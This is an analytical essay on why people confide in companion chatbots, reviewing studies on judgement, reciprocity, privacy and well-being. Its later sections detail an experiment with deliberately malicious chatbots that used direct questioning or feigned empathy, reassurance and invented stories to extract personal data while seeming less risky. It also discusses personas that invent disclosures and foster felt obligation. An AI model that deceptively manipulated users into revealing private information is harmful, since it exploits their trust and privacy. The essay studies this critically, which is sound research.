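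Lucas and colleagues later used the method with service members, who reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard assessment after deployment. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* (2026), which describes this work, warns against concluding that they felt less ashamed. They may just be telling a machine to avoid the people whose opinion they fear, and may go on hiding the problem from those people.

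Recent users of language models often give similar reasons. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) reports on mothers who had moved from Facebook groups to language models for advice. They complained that group members judged them before helping, and that administrators could see who had written an anonymous post. One valued the chatbot for "No risk of judgmental comments". Adolescents interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* (2026) raised another concern, being a burden. One said, "You can rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying."

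These accounts explain why people choose a chatbot, but they come from people who have already chosen one and often compare it with an unkind audience. Experiments with random assignment offer less support for this view. Smith and colleagues describe one in which students worried less about how they came across to Replika than to a human partner, whether online or face to face. In another, people told a secret to either a chatbot or a human, and coders found the secrets equally intimate. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* cites what may be the same experiment. It reports that people feared judgement less from the chatbot, trusted the human more, and rated their disclosures as equally intimate.

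This is the most serious difficulty for the claim about judgement. If fear of judgement were the main obstacle, reducing it should have produced more intimate secrets. A defender can answer that lower trust in the chatbot cancelled the benefit. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026) cites research suggesting that distrust may outweigh the feeling of safety in high-stakes settings such as medicine. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* also cites an earlier study in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. Freedom from judgement probably matters most for subjects that people are ashamed of and for people who have no sympathetic listener, but it doesn't make chatbots better at drawing out disclosure in general.

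### Early depth, and a partner that remembers

The stranger effect makes this view a rival to the reciprocity view, because the two predict different courses for the same relationship. If users follow social penetration theory, they should open up in stages. If they treat the chatbot as a passing stranger, they should disclose deeply from early on, whether or not it reveals anything, and disclose less as it becomes familiar and its opinion starts to matter. Smith and colleagues do mention interviews with Replika users who disclosed deeply soon after they began. On the need for reciprocity, *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) cites a chatbot whose deep reciprocal disclosures failed to foster intimacy, though that result concerns closeness rather than disclosure.

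A companion chatbot, however, stays after hearing a secret, unlike Simmel's traveller. Nell will still be there on Monday and may ask how the review went. Operators advertise this continuity, but it could bring back the risk that people avoid by confiding in a stranger. According to *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), people may feel more judged by a conversational program when it looks more human or recalls precisely what they said. If so, the features that make a chatbot a better companion also make it less like a stranger.

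Defenders of the view can reply that a stranger's departure matters only because it removes the social consequences. A chatbot may remember a user's confession, but it will not avoid the user at work, tell their sister or get tired of hearing about it. So a user could know the chatbot well and still risk little by confiding in it. The closest human comparison is a therapist, who remembers what the patient says but is not part of the patient's social life.

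The reply is plausible, but it removes one of the predictions that distinguished the view. If familiarity is harmless as long as a confession has no consequences, there is no reason to expect people to disclose less as they get to know the chatbot. The reply also depends on users thinking only about the chatbot's reaction and not about the company that stores the conversation.

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version received a summary of the earlier conversations, another received answers from an initial survey, and a third kept no information about the user from one day to the next. The number of disclosures rose over the sessions with all three, and rose faster with the version given summaries. Users did not find that version any creepier than the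 one without memory.

That is roughly the opposite of what the passing-stranger comparison predicts, but the difference between versions was small. People made an average of 3.34 disclosures per session with the version that remembered and 3.04 with the one that did not, a difference that was not quite reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People's ratings of how deep and intimate their conversations were also rose, but memory made no difference to these ratings. The researchers set a different topic each day, which may account for some of the rise. Memory may also have helped by making it easier for the chatbot to ask good questions, such as whether a user's brother has called since their argument the day before.

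Other evidence on familiarity is mixed. Users' disclosures to Mitsuku neither rose nor fell significantly over seven conversations. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people told a social robot more and more over ten conversations in five weeks. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Laura Vardoulakis in which patients tried harder to look good to a virtual human as time went on, but less hard with a text-based system. A face may make a machine's opinion seem to matter in a way that text does not. If so, users may still feel safe with a text-only companion even after it becomes familiar.

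## The view that a chatbot cannot take part in mutual disclosure

The two views so far disagree about why users open up, but neither depends on whether the chatbot has really told the user anything. Defenders of a third view accept that users disclose a great deal but deny that a chatbot discloses anything in return. They therefore think the exchange only superficially resembles two people getting to know each other.

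Monti et al. (2026) hold a version of this view, writing that chatbots built on language models cannot reciprocate and that any emotional bond runs only from the person to the machine. They also take up Aimee van Wynsberghe's 2022 charge that social robots deceive people into believing both that the machine can reciprocate and that it deserves something back from them.

The view that a chatbot cannot take part in mutual disclosure can be a claim about the exchange or about users. The first claim is that the chatbot's half of the exchange is missing, which no amount of disclosure by users could refute. The second is a prediction that users get less from confiding in a chatbot than in a person, and it needs evidence. The case for the first claim rests on three of the conditions of human confiding: each person has something true to tell, has something to lose by telling it, and chooses whom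 to tell.

### Something true to tell

Smith and colleagues argue that chatbots have no memories, fears or experiences to disclose. For example, the chatbot persona Nell describes growing up by the sea and crying in a car park after her first work review. She had neither experience, so her descriptions contain no information about anyone and are not self-disclosure.

This differs from ordinary lying. If Owen had made up his story about freezing in an emergency, Ruth could find out, because other people know some of what he has really done in emergencies. Nell has no real history that the story could be hiding, so nobody could catch Nell this way.

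True confidences also help people know what to expect of each other. After hearing Owen's story, Ruth has some reason to think he may need prompting in the next emergency. Nell's memory of crying predicts very little, because the operator can change how the chatbot behaves.

In 2023, the company behind Replika temporarily removed sexual role-play from the program, and users learned that part of what they thought they knew about their companion had been a product setting. According to Smith and colleagues, the change made some companions unrecognisable to their users. Negative posts on Replika's Reddit forum were more common for close to a month afterwards. Users were plainly attached to something, since those who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health in a survey.

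A chatbot can say true things about itself, as Moon's computer did when it talked about its processor. A current one could truthfully say that it runs on a language model and keeps notes about the user. But these facts belong to the outer layer in the onion model of disclosure, since they apply equally to every user's copy and anyone could read them in the product's documentation. Designers therefore have to choose between disclosures that are true and shallow and disclosures that are intimate and invented. Someone who suspects that language models have inner states of some kind might hope for disclosures that are both true and intimate, but a chatbot's story about a seaside childhood would still be false.

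### A cost in telling it

According to the trust explanation of reciprocity, Ruth can trust Owen because what he has confided in her makes him vulnerable to her. The economist Thomas Schelling's work on promises helps explain why.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would promise to stay silent, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then safely let him go, because he can reveal the secret if the prisoner informs on him.

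In *Codes of the Underworld*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta (2009) applied this reasoning to criminals, who cannot take a cheating partner to court. He devotes a chapter to "information as hostage". If two people each know that the other has committed a violent act, each can use that knowledge if the relationship goes wrong. An article published by Canada's federal police, the RCMP, describes hostage-taking as a way to secure commitments where trust is low and no third party will enforce them. It compares this with a British ceremony in which a member of parliament stays at Buckingham Palace until the monarch returns safely from giving the annual speech.

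Washington Monthly's *how violence is a source of trust* (2013) notes that active mafiosi are difficult to interview, so the idea that sharing compromising information helps people cooperate is hard to test where it matters most. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) tested it in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* on students, who first earned the label "dove" or "hawk" according to how cooperatively they behaved. Hawks could then reveal their label before an interaction that required trust, which let their partner penalise them afterwards. Even in this artificial setting, students saw the advantage of exposing themselves and used it to cooperate.

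Gambetta and Przepiorka add that the strategy relies on people outside the pair, who punish breaches of a norm without knowing that they are helping to enforce the pair's bargain. A secret can serve as a hostage only if somebody would think worse of its owner for it. Owen has customers and a family who might think worse of him, but nobody will think worse of Nell, so Nell has no secret that could serve as a hostage.

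Suppose, using invented numbers, that Owen would gain 3 by repeating Ruth's story, perhaps because it would entertain the rest of the first-aid course. Ruth would then repeat his, and he would lose 10. He would end up 7 worse off, so he keeps quiet. A listener who has no secret would gain the 3 and lose nothing.

| Listener | Gain from leaking | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has told an equally damaging secret | 3 | 10 | −7 |
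| Has no secret | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Has no secret, but faces a 10% chance of a fine of 50 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The example also suggests why people usually match the depth of a confidence. If Owen had admitted only to something whose exposure would leave him 2 worse off, he would still have come out 1 ahead by leaking Ruth's secret, and she would have been unwise to rely on him. Ruth is also exposed until Owen confesses in turn, so people may prefer to take turns and begin with small confidences.

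The last row weakens the case against chatbots because an outside penalty can replace mutual exposure as a way to make a listener reliable. Schelling observed that the right to be sued is one of the most valuable rights in business. Washington Monthly treats this right as the equivalent of criminals' knowledge of each other's violence. A company that can be sued can make promises others will believe. Similarly, a patient can confide in a therapist who reveals nothing, partly because the therapist could lose a licence for talking.

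A penalty deters leaking only if it is large and likely enough. With a 5 per cent chance of the same fine, the expected cost falls to 2.5 and leaking becomes profitable again. For a companion chatbot, the penalty would have to fall on the operator, since the persona has no money or reputation of its own.

The argument also treats the listener as one party, but the user of a companion chatbot deals with two, the persona and the company that operates it. The persona has no secret of its own, but it also gains nothing by leaking the user's, so a user who thinks only about Nell does not need a secret to hold as a hostage. The company may gain from a leak and has confided nothing in the user. A user who thinks about the company therefore has good reason to want a hostage, and Nell's invented secrets cannot serve as one.

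The hostage argument explains how a secret stays safe once someone has told it, but not why anyone would want to confide in a friend. Ruth may talk because she is ashamed and wants relief. Some users also tell Replika things they have told nobody else, even though it has nothing to lose, which would be surprising if people usually needed a hostage before confiding. Perhaps these users see no danger in the persona, as the view about freedom from judgement would suggest. Or hostages may matter mainly between people with strong reasons to distrust each other, such as kidnappers and their prisoners.

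The same lack of risk means that Nell's confidences, unlike Owen's, are no sign that anyone trusts the user.

### A choice of whom to tell

Around 1970, philosophers trying to explain the value of privacy treated choice as central to intimacy. *Conceptualizing Privacy* (Solove, 2002) describes their accounts, including Charles Fried's. Fried defined intimacy as sharing information about one's actions, beliefs or emotions that one does not share with everyone and has the right not to share with anyone. On this account, privacy gives people "the moral capital which we spend in friendship and love". Ruth's story about her brother's seizure is worth something to Owen partly because she has kept it from her family.

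James Rachels made a similar argument in 1975. Our relationships with friends, spouses, employers and doctors differ partly in what each gets to know about us. If we could not control who has information about us, we could not maintain these different relationships. Santa Clara University's *Why We Care About Privacy* gives the example of a married couple under constant observation, who could not have the intimacy a marriage should have.

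By Fried's standard, a persona has nothing to share selectively, because the operator offers the same seaside childhood, or another like it, to anyone who downloads the program. A chatbot can imitate reserve, as XiaoIce did when it told a user that its love life was a secret, but it had no love life to keep from him and no one else to tell instead. A user who tells a chatbot something they have told nobody else is sharing selectively in Fried's sense, so an exchange can be intimate on the user's side only.

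Jeffrey Reiman thought that Fried and Rachels had emphasized the wrong thing. His 1976 essay *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood* responds to Rachels and two other philosophers. As Solove reports the objection, people tell a psychoanalyst things they might hesitate to tell a friend or lover, but this does not make the relationship intimate. Similarly, a doctor examining a patient has access to the patient's body that almost nobody else has, but the examination is not sexually intimate. For Reiman, what matters is "the context of caring which makes the sharing of personal information significant".

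If scarce information does not create intimacy, it matters less that Nell has none to share. But the condition Reiman puts in its place is at least as hard for a program to satisfy. A chatbot can produce the words of a caring friend, but so can an actor, so the words alone do not show that it cares. Reiman's point also weakens the inference, which researchers sometimes make, that users who disclose more to a chatbot are closer to it. A person can tell a chatbot a secret they have never told anyone and still be no closer to it than to an analyst.

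A later philosopher, Julie Inness, argued, in Solove's summary, that intimate acts draw their meaning from the love, care or liking that motivates them. A user who confides in Nell out of affection therefore performs an intimate act, whatever Nell is. The accounts of Fried, Reiman and Inness imply different conclusions about the user, but none of them gives the chatbot a way to reciprocate.

### Influence in one direction

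Smith and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the psychology of close relationships. They start from Harold Kelley and colleagues' 1983 definition, which says that two people have a relationship if each influences the other, and a close one if that influence is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting.

Chatbots do well on the last two. In one survey, 19 Replika users spent an average of two to three hours a day with it. In another, 92 users had been in their current relationship with a companion chatbot for almost six months on average. Diversity is more doubtful because users only talk with Replika, though their subjects include science, sex, current events and their mental health. Friends also cook together, look after each other's children and sit in silence on long drives.

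Smith and colleagues see the greatest difference in strength of influence. Some users report changing their habits on a chatbot's advice, and a poor reply can leave them distressed, but the user can change only what the chatbot says. Even if the chatbot remembered Friday's work review perfectly, it would have nothing at stake in how the review went. Smith and colleagues expected better software to overcome poor memory and many other limits, but not to make the influence mutual.

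A persona has no tangible needs, so the user cannot look after it as they might a person, for example by giving up an evening or driving them to hospital. Smith and colleagues cite research in which sacrificing for a partner produced positive feelings and improved the relationship, and other research linking giving support to lower mortality. They think chatbot users miss these benefits, as well as practice in negotiating with someone who wants something different.

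Some users would disagree that they have nobody to look after, since they describe Replika as having needs. Some designers also make chatbots seem dependent on the user's daily return. According to Smith and colleagues, this can make people feel obliged to tend to the program constantly. A user can therefore feel needed, but meeting an invented need does no good to anyone else, and it is unclear whether it does the user as much good as meeting a real one.

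A companion chatbot also cannot choose its user, because it shows interest in anyone who downloads it. Smith and colleagues argue that people value being chosen because the person choosing has limited energy and could have spent it on someone else. The chatbot resembles a speed dater who is interested in everybody. Paul Eastwick and colleagues found in 2007 that such daters put people off, while people tended to like those who were particularly interested in them.

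To support this point, Smith and colleagues cite the 2022 experiment by Michelle Drouin and colleagues, in which students worried less about how they came across to Replika. Each student talked for 20 minutes to a person face to face, to a person online or to Replika. The conversations with Replika had the most positive tone and the most positive emotion, but students rated the human partners as more likable and more responsive. Smith and colleagues suggest that positivity may be less rewarding when it is unconditional than when it comes from a selective person.

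This explanation is possible, but the experiment did not test it because it did not vary how selective the partner was. Replika may instead have given worse replies, since the version in use by 2022 was far less capable than current models. A cheerful reply that misses the point is positive but not responsive. Students also had only 20 minutes, which is little time to come to value being chosen. A better test would compare two chatbots that give equally good replies, only one of which sometimes declines to talk.

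In a survey of 101 existing Replika users, however, people felt closer to Replika, more satisfied with the relationship and better supported than they did with colleagues, acquaintances or even a close friend. Only a close family member rated as highly. These people had chosen Replika and stayed with it, so they are hardly typical. Smith and colleagues find that, across studies, results for existing users tend to be favourable, while people whom researchers assign to a chatbot soon lose interest. The missing conditions may matter a great deal to most people but rather little to those who keep using a chatbot.

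### Well-being and heavy disclosure

If one-sided disclosure is a poor substitute for mutual disclosure, people who confide heavily in companion chatbots might be worse off. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern among 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to personas that they or other users have created. They measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging.

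People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those with other main purposes, with a coefficient of −0.48 after adjusting for intensity of use, age, gender, relationship status and length of use. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship as their main purpose, though 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". The result did not depend entirely on the main purpose people chose, because the link was still negative when Zhang and colleagues used those descriptions (−0.32) or the chat histories that 237 participants donated (−0.27).

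The link was stronger among people who said they were more willing to disclose personal things to chatbots. In the model that tested this, the coefficient for companionship was −0.28 at the average level of disclosure and fell by a further 0.38 for each standard deviation above it. These estimates imply a deficit of 0.66 for companionship users one standard deviation above the average, and no deficit for those one standard deviation below it.

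The evidence for this second pattern is weaker than for the first. The pattern appeared only when Zhang and colleagues classified people by their stated main purpose, which left roughly 130 companionship users. When they used the free-text descriptions instead, the extra effect of disclosure shrank to −0.11 and could easily have been chance. When they used the chat histories, the statistical model did not produce a usable estimate.

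Even a firm correlation would not show that confiding in chatbots makes people unhappy. Zhang and colleagues surveyed everyone once, so they cannot tell whether the confiding or the unhappiness came first. A man who has just lost his wife may be miserable, look for company and have a lot to say, all because of her death. This reading is plausible because 60.8 per cent of the donated conversations with high disclosure involved emotional distress and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts, and few of those troubles are likely to have begun with the chatbot.

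The measure of well-being adds to the problem because two of its six questions concern loneliness and social support, and people often want a companion because they are lonely or lack support. People with fewer friends and relatives to talk to were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, and more willing to disclose to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use either made up for a small social circle or made the disadvantage worse.

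The survey also did not compare people who confide in chatbots with people who confide in friends. People in distress do both, so those who confide heavily in friends might also report low well-being. To attribute low well-being to the lack of mutual disclosure, researchers would have to show that similar people do better after telling the same things to someone who can confide in return. The four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues assigned people at random, but it varied the topics and the chatbot's voice, so it does not provide this comparison.

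### The exchange as fiction

One reply to the critics is that they misunderstand what users are doing. Readers of a novel do not feel cheated because the heroine's childhood never happened. If users likewise treat the persona as a character, they can judge Nell's seaside memories as good or bad fiction, and it does not matter that the memories disclose nothing.

Evidence from Character.AI partly supports this reply. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68 per cent of the donated sessions, and they acknowledge that apparent companionship can be part of storytelling. Among people who used the service mainly for entertainment, about half still described their chatbot in relationship terms. Some apparent confiding on such services may also be fictional. A user who plays a grieving widow discloses nothing about themselves, but software that counts intimate statements could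 easily record the role-play as deep disclosure.

The appeal to fiction explains only part of the exchange. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". The researchers paraphrased the wording to protect the person's privacy, but the memory was apparently real, even though the parent was make-believe. Readers of novels rarely tell the characters about their own childhoods, so the appeal to fiction better explains why users tolerate the persona's disclosures than why they make truthful ones themselves.

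Smith and colleagues use the term "dual consciousness" for the way Replika users feel connected to a companion while knowing it is a program. One user wrote that although the companion was an AI and the program an app, "she does genuinely make me happy". People respond to films in a similar way, except that a film does not ask them questions. How far users keep both thoughts in mind, and what changes when they do, are empirical questions about belief.

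### Whether feeling understood is enough

Another reply is that, in Reis and Shaver's intimacy process model, intimacy requires the discloser to feel understood but does not require the listener to disclose anything. A user could therefore come to feel close to a chatbot even if what it discloses is untrue, puts it at no risk and is not something it chose to share.

Several experiments that Smith and colleagues describe fit this reply. In one, talking to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as chatting online with a human, and more than watching videos or doing nothing. In another, people rated a language model's written responses to personal experiences as more compassionate than those of human writers, including trained crisis responders.

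Invented disclosures can also help. Jingbo Meng and Yue Dai had people discuss something stressful with a chatbot. Stress fell most when the chatbot both validated their feelings and disclosed something about itself, and less when it did only one. If a disclosure had to be true or risky for the speaker to do any good, the chatbot's should have added nothing. It may have worked as another way of showing that the user's problem made sense.

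These results do not show that a chatbot's responses affect people exactly as a person's do. The students in Drouin and colleagues' study found human partners more responsive than Replika. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that a language model produced greater closeness than human partners only when people believed it was human. How cared for users feel may depend on who they assume is caring for them.

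Critics can also accept all of these findings. Reis and Shaver describe how one person comes to feel close to another, while Reiman describes a relationship in which someone actually cares. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbour is fond of him may feel close to the neighbour, tell him everything and be happier for it, but they are still not close friends. His mistaken belief is enough to explain why he talks. Likewise, a user who feels understood can make real disclosures even if the program understands nothing. The absence of a second discloser is therefore a much better argument about what the relationship is than about how much the user will reveal.

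## Which part of the conversation makes users reveal more

Suppose the user with a work review on Friday mentions it to Nell. She replies that she was sick with nerves before her own, says anyone would find the waiting hard, and asks which part the user dreads most. If the user then confides something, the cause could be her disclosure, her sympathy or her question. Companion chatbots usually offer all three together, so ordinary conversations can't separate their effects. Separating them requires experiments that add or remove one while keeping the others the same, and few have done this cleanly.

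### Four chatbots that collected personal details

The largest experiment on the subject comes from computer security. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, wanted to find out how well a chatbot could collect personal information if someone built it for that purpose. They compared four strategies:

- The ordinary chatbot just chatted, with no special strategy.
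- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation.
- The benefit-first chatbot did what the user wanted, such as suggesting books, and then asked for personal information.
- The "reciprocal" chatbot also helped and asked, but it added sympathy, reassurance and short stories.

Each strategy ran on three language models, which made twelve chatbots. Two were versions of Meta's Llama 3, one much larger than the other, and the third was a small model from Mistral.

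Zhan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and randomly assigned each to one chatbot. Participants could talk about anything. They knew only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot, and learned its real purpose afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. The researchers dropped people who failed attention checks, barely chatted or gave the same answer to every survey question, which left 502 participants, 40 to 45 for each chatbot.

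Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. To check the software, one researcher coded 60 of the conversations by hand. The agreement score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

People told the ordinary chatbot hardly anything personal, and most of its counts were close to zero. They revealed significantly more to the reciprocal chatbot, and significantly more still to the direct and benefit-first chatbots, with no reliable difference between those two.

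Most accounts of the trial give a different impression. Desmarais's Euronews article, *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information* (2025), reports that chatbots using empathy or emotional support "extracted the most information". King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), calls the reciprocal strategies the most effective, as do Zhan and colleagues in their conference slides.

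The reciprocal chatbot was the most effective if "effective" means getting true information from people who don't notice anything wrong, which is what a scammer wants. Participants thought it less of a risk to their privacy than the direct and benefit-first chatbots, and gave it fewer false answers. But it didn't collect the most details, so the trial is poor evidence that a friendly manner makes people reveal more than blunt questions do.

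The press release also contains the most quotable number, that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information, but it doesn't specify what is being compared. The figure isn't in the paper, which presents the counts as a chart and a set of significance tests. It is presumably the result for the most productive chatbot or strategy divided by the result for an ordinary one. It can't come from the trial's separate comparison with a web form, because those percentages give ratios of about 4 or about 14.

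A ratio like this means little when the smaller number is near zero. If, to use invented figures, people gave an average of 0.8 details to the ordinary chatbot and 10 to the direct one, the ratio would be 12.5. If each person had given the ordinary chatbot one more detail, the ratio would have been 5.6, even though the direct chatbot did no worse. Whatever the ratio compares, it can't measure the benefit of empathy, because the empathetic chatbot didn't collect the most details.

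### How much of the difference was asking

The direct chatbot differed from the ordinary one mainly by asking for personal information, which the ordinary chatbot rarely did in 85 per cent of its conversations. The other three chatbots, including the direct one, asked about equally often, and all three collected far more personal information than the ordinary one. This fits the analysis of Mitsuku's conversations, in which users disclosed more when the chatbot asked more questions, but not detectably more when it disclosed more about itself.

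The differences between language models support the same conclusion. The Mistral model usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges, then switched to answering the user's questions, and collected the least personal information. The larger Llama model tended to ask several questions at once and collected the most. One participant replied, "Those are a lot of questions, one at a time maybe?" Participants felt that this model asked for too much, but they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller models.

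The larger model was also better at conversation. When one participant claimed to like dancing with squirrels, it gave some facts about squirrels and then asked whether the participant had family or roommates to share this life with. Its higher count may be partly due to this skill as well as to the number of questions it asked, but the trial cannot separate the two effects.

Although the three malicious chatbots asked equally often, the reciprocal one got fewer details, probably because it asked about different things. Its questions followed from the participant's worries, while the direct and benefit-first chatbots kept returning to names, ages and towns. For example, one participant wanted help with a possible change of job. After a reasonable question about the current job, the benefit-first chatbot asked for the participant's name and age. The participant had expected questions about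 skills and had to repeat the original request to return to the topic. Irrelevant questions like these are irritating, but each answer still adds to the number of details disclosed.

Asking in a conversation also led far more people to reveal something than asking on a form. Zhan and colleagues showed an optional web form to 50 more people who expected a chat to follow, and promised them a more personal experience if they filled it in. Only 12 (24 per cent) gave any information, compared with 97.5 per cent of people who had talked to the benefit-first version of the larger Llama model and 93 per cent of those who had talked to its reciprocal version.

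This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage. The researchers picked the two groups that had revealed the most. They also compared the share of people who completed every field of the form (6 per cent) with the average share of the chatbots' questions that people answered (84 and 88 per cent), which are different measures. The form also had a skip button, whereas people in a conversation have to ignore a question or refuse to answer it. Even so, the gap between 24 per cent and more than 90 is too large for these flaws to explain easily.

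What people wrote also differed. The fullest answer to the form's final, open question was that the person loved their family and enjoyed reading books. In the trial itself, someone asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, and it asked how the couple had met. A form can't ask a follow-up like this because its questions are written in advance. The participant replied that the couple had met at 16 and grown close slowly, and that the participant's mother had opposed the relationship and still did.

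### What "reciprocal" meant

The name "reciprocal chatbot" is unfortunate in a test of whether users return a chatbot's confidences, because the short stories this chatbot told came from other people's experiences. A story about a colleague who cried after a bad review, for example, would reveal nothing about the chatbot itself. The chatbot also showed empathy, validated people's feelings, avoided judging them and promised confidentiality.

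So the trial did not isolate the effect of self-disclosure or sympathy. Promising confidentiality or asking relevant questions could each have reduced the perceived risk on its own. *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary on the website of HASP Lab, the research group behind the trial, still lists "reciprocal self-disclosure" among the strategies that worked especially well. A note at the end says ChatGPT helped to write the summary.

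In their comments, many participants praised the reciprocal chatbot's manner, and none complained about its emotional support. A few disliked its stories, which they called "inauthentic" and "unnecessary" because they knew they were talking to a machine. One asked why it wanted the information, adding, "You're just an AI". Zhan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot of this kind could drop the stories and rely on emotional support. That is a guess from a handful of comments, but it fits the case of the factory robot, where at least one listener said nothing more after the robot repeated what other people had told it.

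### Amount, depth, truthfulness and comfort

The direct chatbot won on one outcome and lost on others, which is why it matters exactly what an experimenter measures. Four outcomes are easy to run together under the phrase "revealing more":

- Amount is how much a person tells, counted in details, statements or words.
- Depth is how private those things are.
- Truthfulness is whether they are true.
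- Comfort is how safe and at ease the person feels about telling them. Researchers usually measure it through ratings of trust, perceived risk or willingness to disclose.

The trial measured how many details people revealed, but not how deep they were, because the software gave every detail the same weight. The most common details were age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Health problems and income came up less often. Someone who gives an age, a country and a job scores three. Ruth's account of freezing while her brother had a seizure might score one or two, though she has kept it from her whole family. The reciprocal chatbot quite possibly drew out deeper disclosures than the direct one, since it asked about people's worries, but a count of details could not show this.

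People who talked to the direct and benefit-first chatbots were also more likely to say afterwards that they had given false or incomplete information. Some had said so during the conversation. One participant gave the name Josh and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". Others gave only vague answers, such as that they lived in Europe or in a small city.

Zhan and colleagues checked whether these reports were honest. They sampled 70 people who said they had given false information and 70 who said they had not, and compared what they had told the chatbot with Prolific's records. Of the 61 people they could check, 57 had reported accurately. Among the 40 confirmed cases of false information, 16 people had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the benefit-first one, 4 to the reciprocal one and 3 to the ordinary one. The low count is more meaningful for the reciprocal chatbot than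 for the ordinary one, which seldom asked for anything that people might want to lie about.

The researchers could already see the true answers in Prolific's records, so lying to the chatbot hid nothing from them. That suggests people were reacting to the chatbot's behaviour rather than to the study.

The reciprocal chatbot collected fewer details than the direct one, but it could have collected more true ones. The trial does not settle this, because it shows how many people gave false information but not what share of the details were false. To use invented figures, if the direct chatbot got 10 details per person and the reciprocal one got 6, with 5 per cent of those 6 false, the reciprocal chatbot would have 5.7 true details. The direct chatbot would have fewer only if more than 43 per cent of its details were false. That share is high but possible, given that some of its users called themselves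 Knight and Anonymous.

Coders found signs of discomfort with the questions in 33.6 per cent of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19 per cent of those with the benefit-first one. One participant felt "like I was being interrogated". No one reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot. But the uncomfortable people revealed more details than the comfortable ones, so comfort ratings, which many of the smaller experiments rely on, can't replace a record of what people said.

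### Changing only what the chatbot discloses

*You Go First* (2023) has the most promising design for testing self-disclosure. In the experiment, 86 people talked to what they thought was a chatbot but was operated by a hidden person, and the researchers randomly decided whether it would answer disclosures with its own. They found "no significant difference" in feelings of friendship, though people trusted the disclosing chatbot more and thought it more empathetic. The reported results don't include how much people revealed, so they are not evidence for or against the idea that a chatbot's disclosures lead users to disclose more. Kleinert and colleagues attribute closeness partly to how much a language model disclosed, but closeness doesn't measure how much users revealed either.

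*I'm Hurt Too* (2023) looked more closely at how people experience a chatbot's self-disclosure. Its 21 Korean-speaking participants, all in their twenties or aged 30, each had one conversation about a painful experience. The chatbot disclosed nothing to one group, only preferences or general insights to a second, and experiences, emotions and vulnerabilities to a third. In interviews afterwards, participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it seemed empathetic, acknowledged them and could help solve the problem. They also described enjoyment and relief.

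Intimacy was harder to produce. Some participants assumed from the start that a chatbot has no feelings, and some experienced the "uncanny valley", unease at something almost human. Each group had about seven people, so the interviews can suggest why a disclosure works or fails but cannot measure how often. Empathy and acknowledgement, two of the three things that encouraged trust, are also forms of responsiveness, which a chatbot could show without disclosing anything.

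Three students at Delft University of Technology ran experiments on chatbots and mental health for their bachelor's theses in June 2025. Their participants rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to answer a chatbot's questions. For ethical reasons, none of the students collected real disclosures.

In *Designing Mental Health Chatbots*, Shan (2025) varied what the chatbot disclosed. The 94 participants played a student about to be expelled for earning too few credits. The chatbot asked about the student's day, feelings and relationships, and participants rated how willing they would be to disclose things such as their worst fears. Average willingness was 2.97 with a chatbot that disclosed nothing, 3.27 with a "factual" one and 3.12 with an "emotional" one, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

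Shan also compared surveys from before and after the conversation. The willingness score fell by 0.29 points with the emotional chatbot, but rose by 0.20 with the factual chatbot and 0.32 with the one that disclosed nothing. This difference was statistically significant and is the opposite of what the reciprocity view predicts. However, the first survey asked whether people were willing to share information about their mental health with a chatbot, while the second asked whether they would feel comfortable sharing it with this one. People may have disliked the emotional chatbot without becoming less open in general.

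The chatbots' wording also complicates the comparison. The factual chatbot revealed little about itself beyond having "supported many" people in similar situations, and mostly made general remarks, such as that academic stress is common among students. Only 44 per cent of its participants identified its style correctly. The emotional chatbot said it remembered how hard it was to keep going when its thoughts felt like too much. This must have sounded odd from a program that had introduced itself as a mental health chatbot. Its script was also fixed, so it claimed to share feelings whatever rating the participant had given.

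(The thesis's abstract has every participant talking to all three chatbots, while its methods section has each talking to one. The statistics fit the methods section.)

Oh and colleagues found that matched personas did better than generic disclosure, and they note that most earlier experimenters had tested only the generic kind. Disappointing results from a scripted "I've felt that too" may therefore be weak evidence about a chatbot whose story fits the user's situation.

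### Changing only how sympathetic it is

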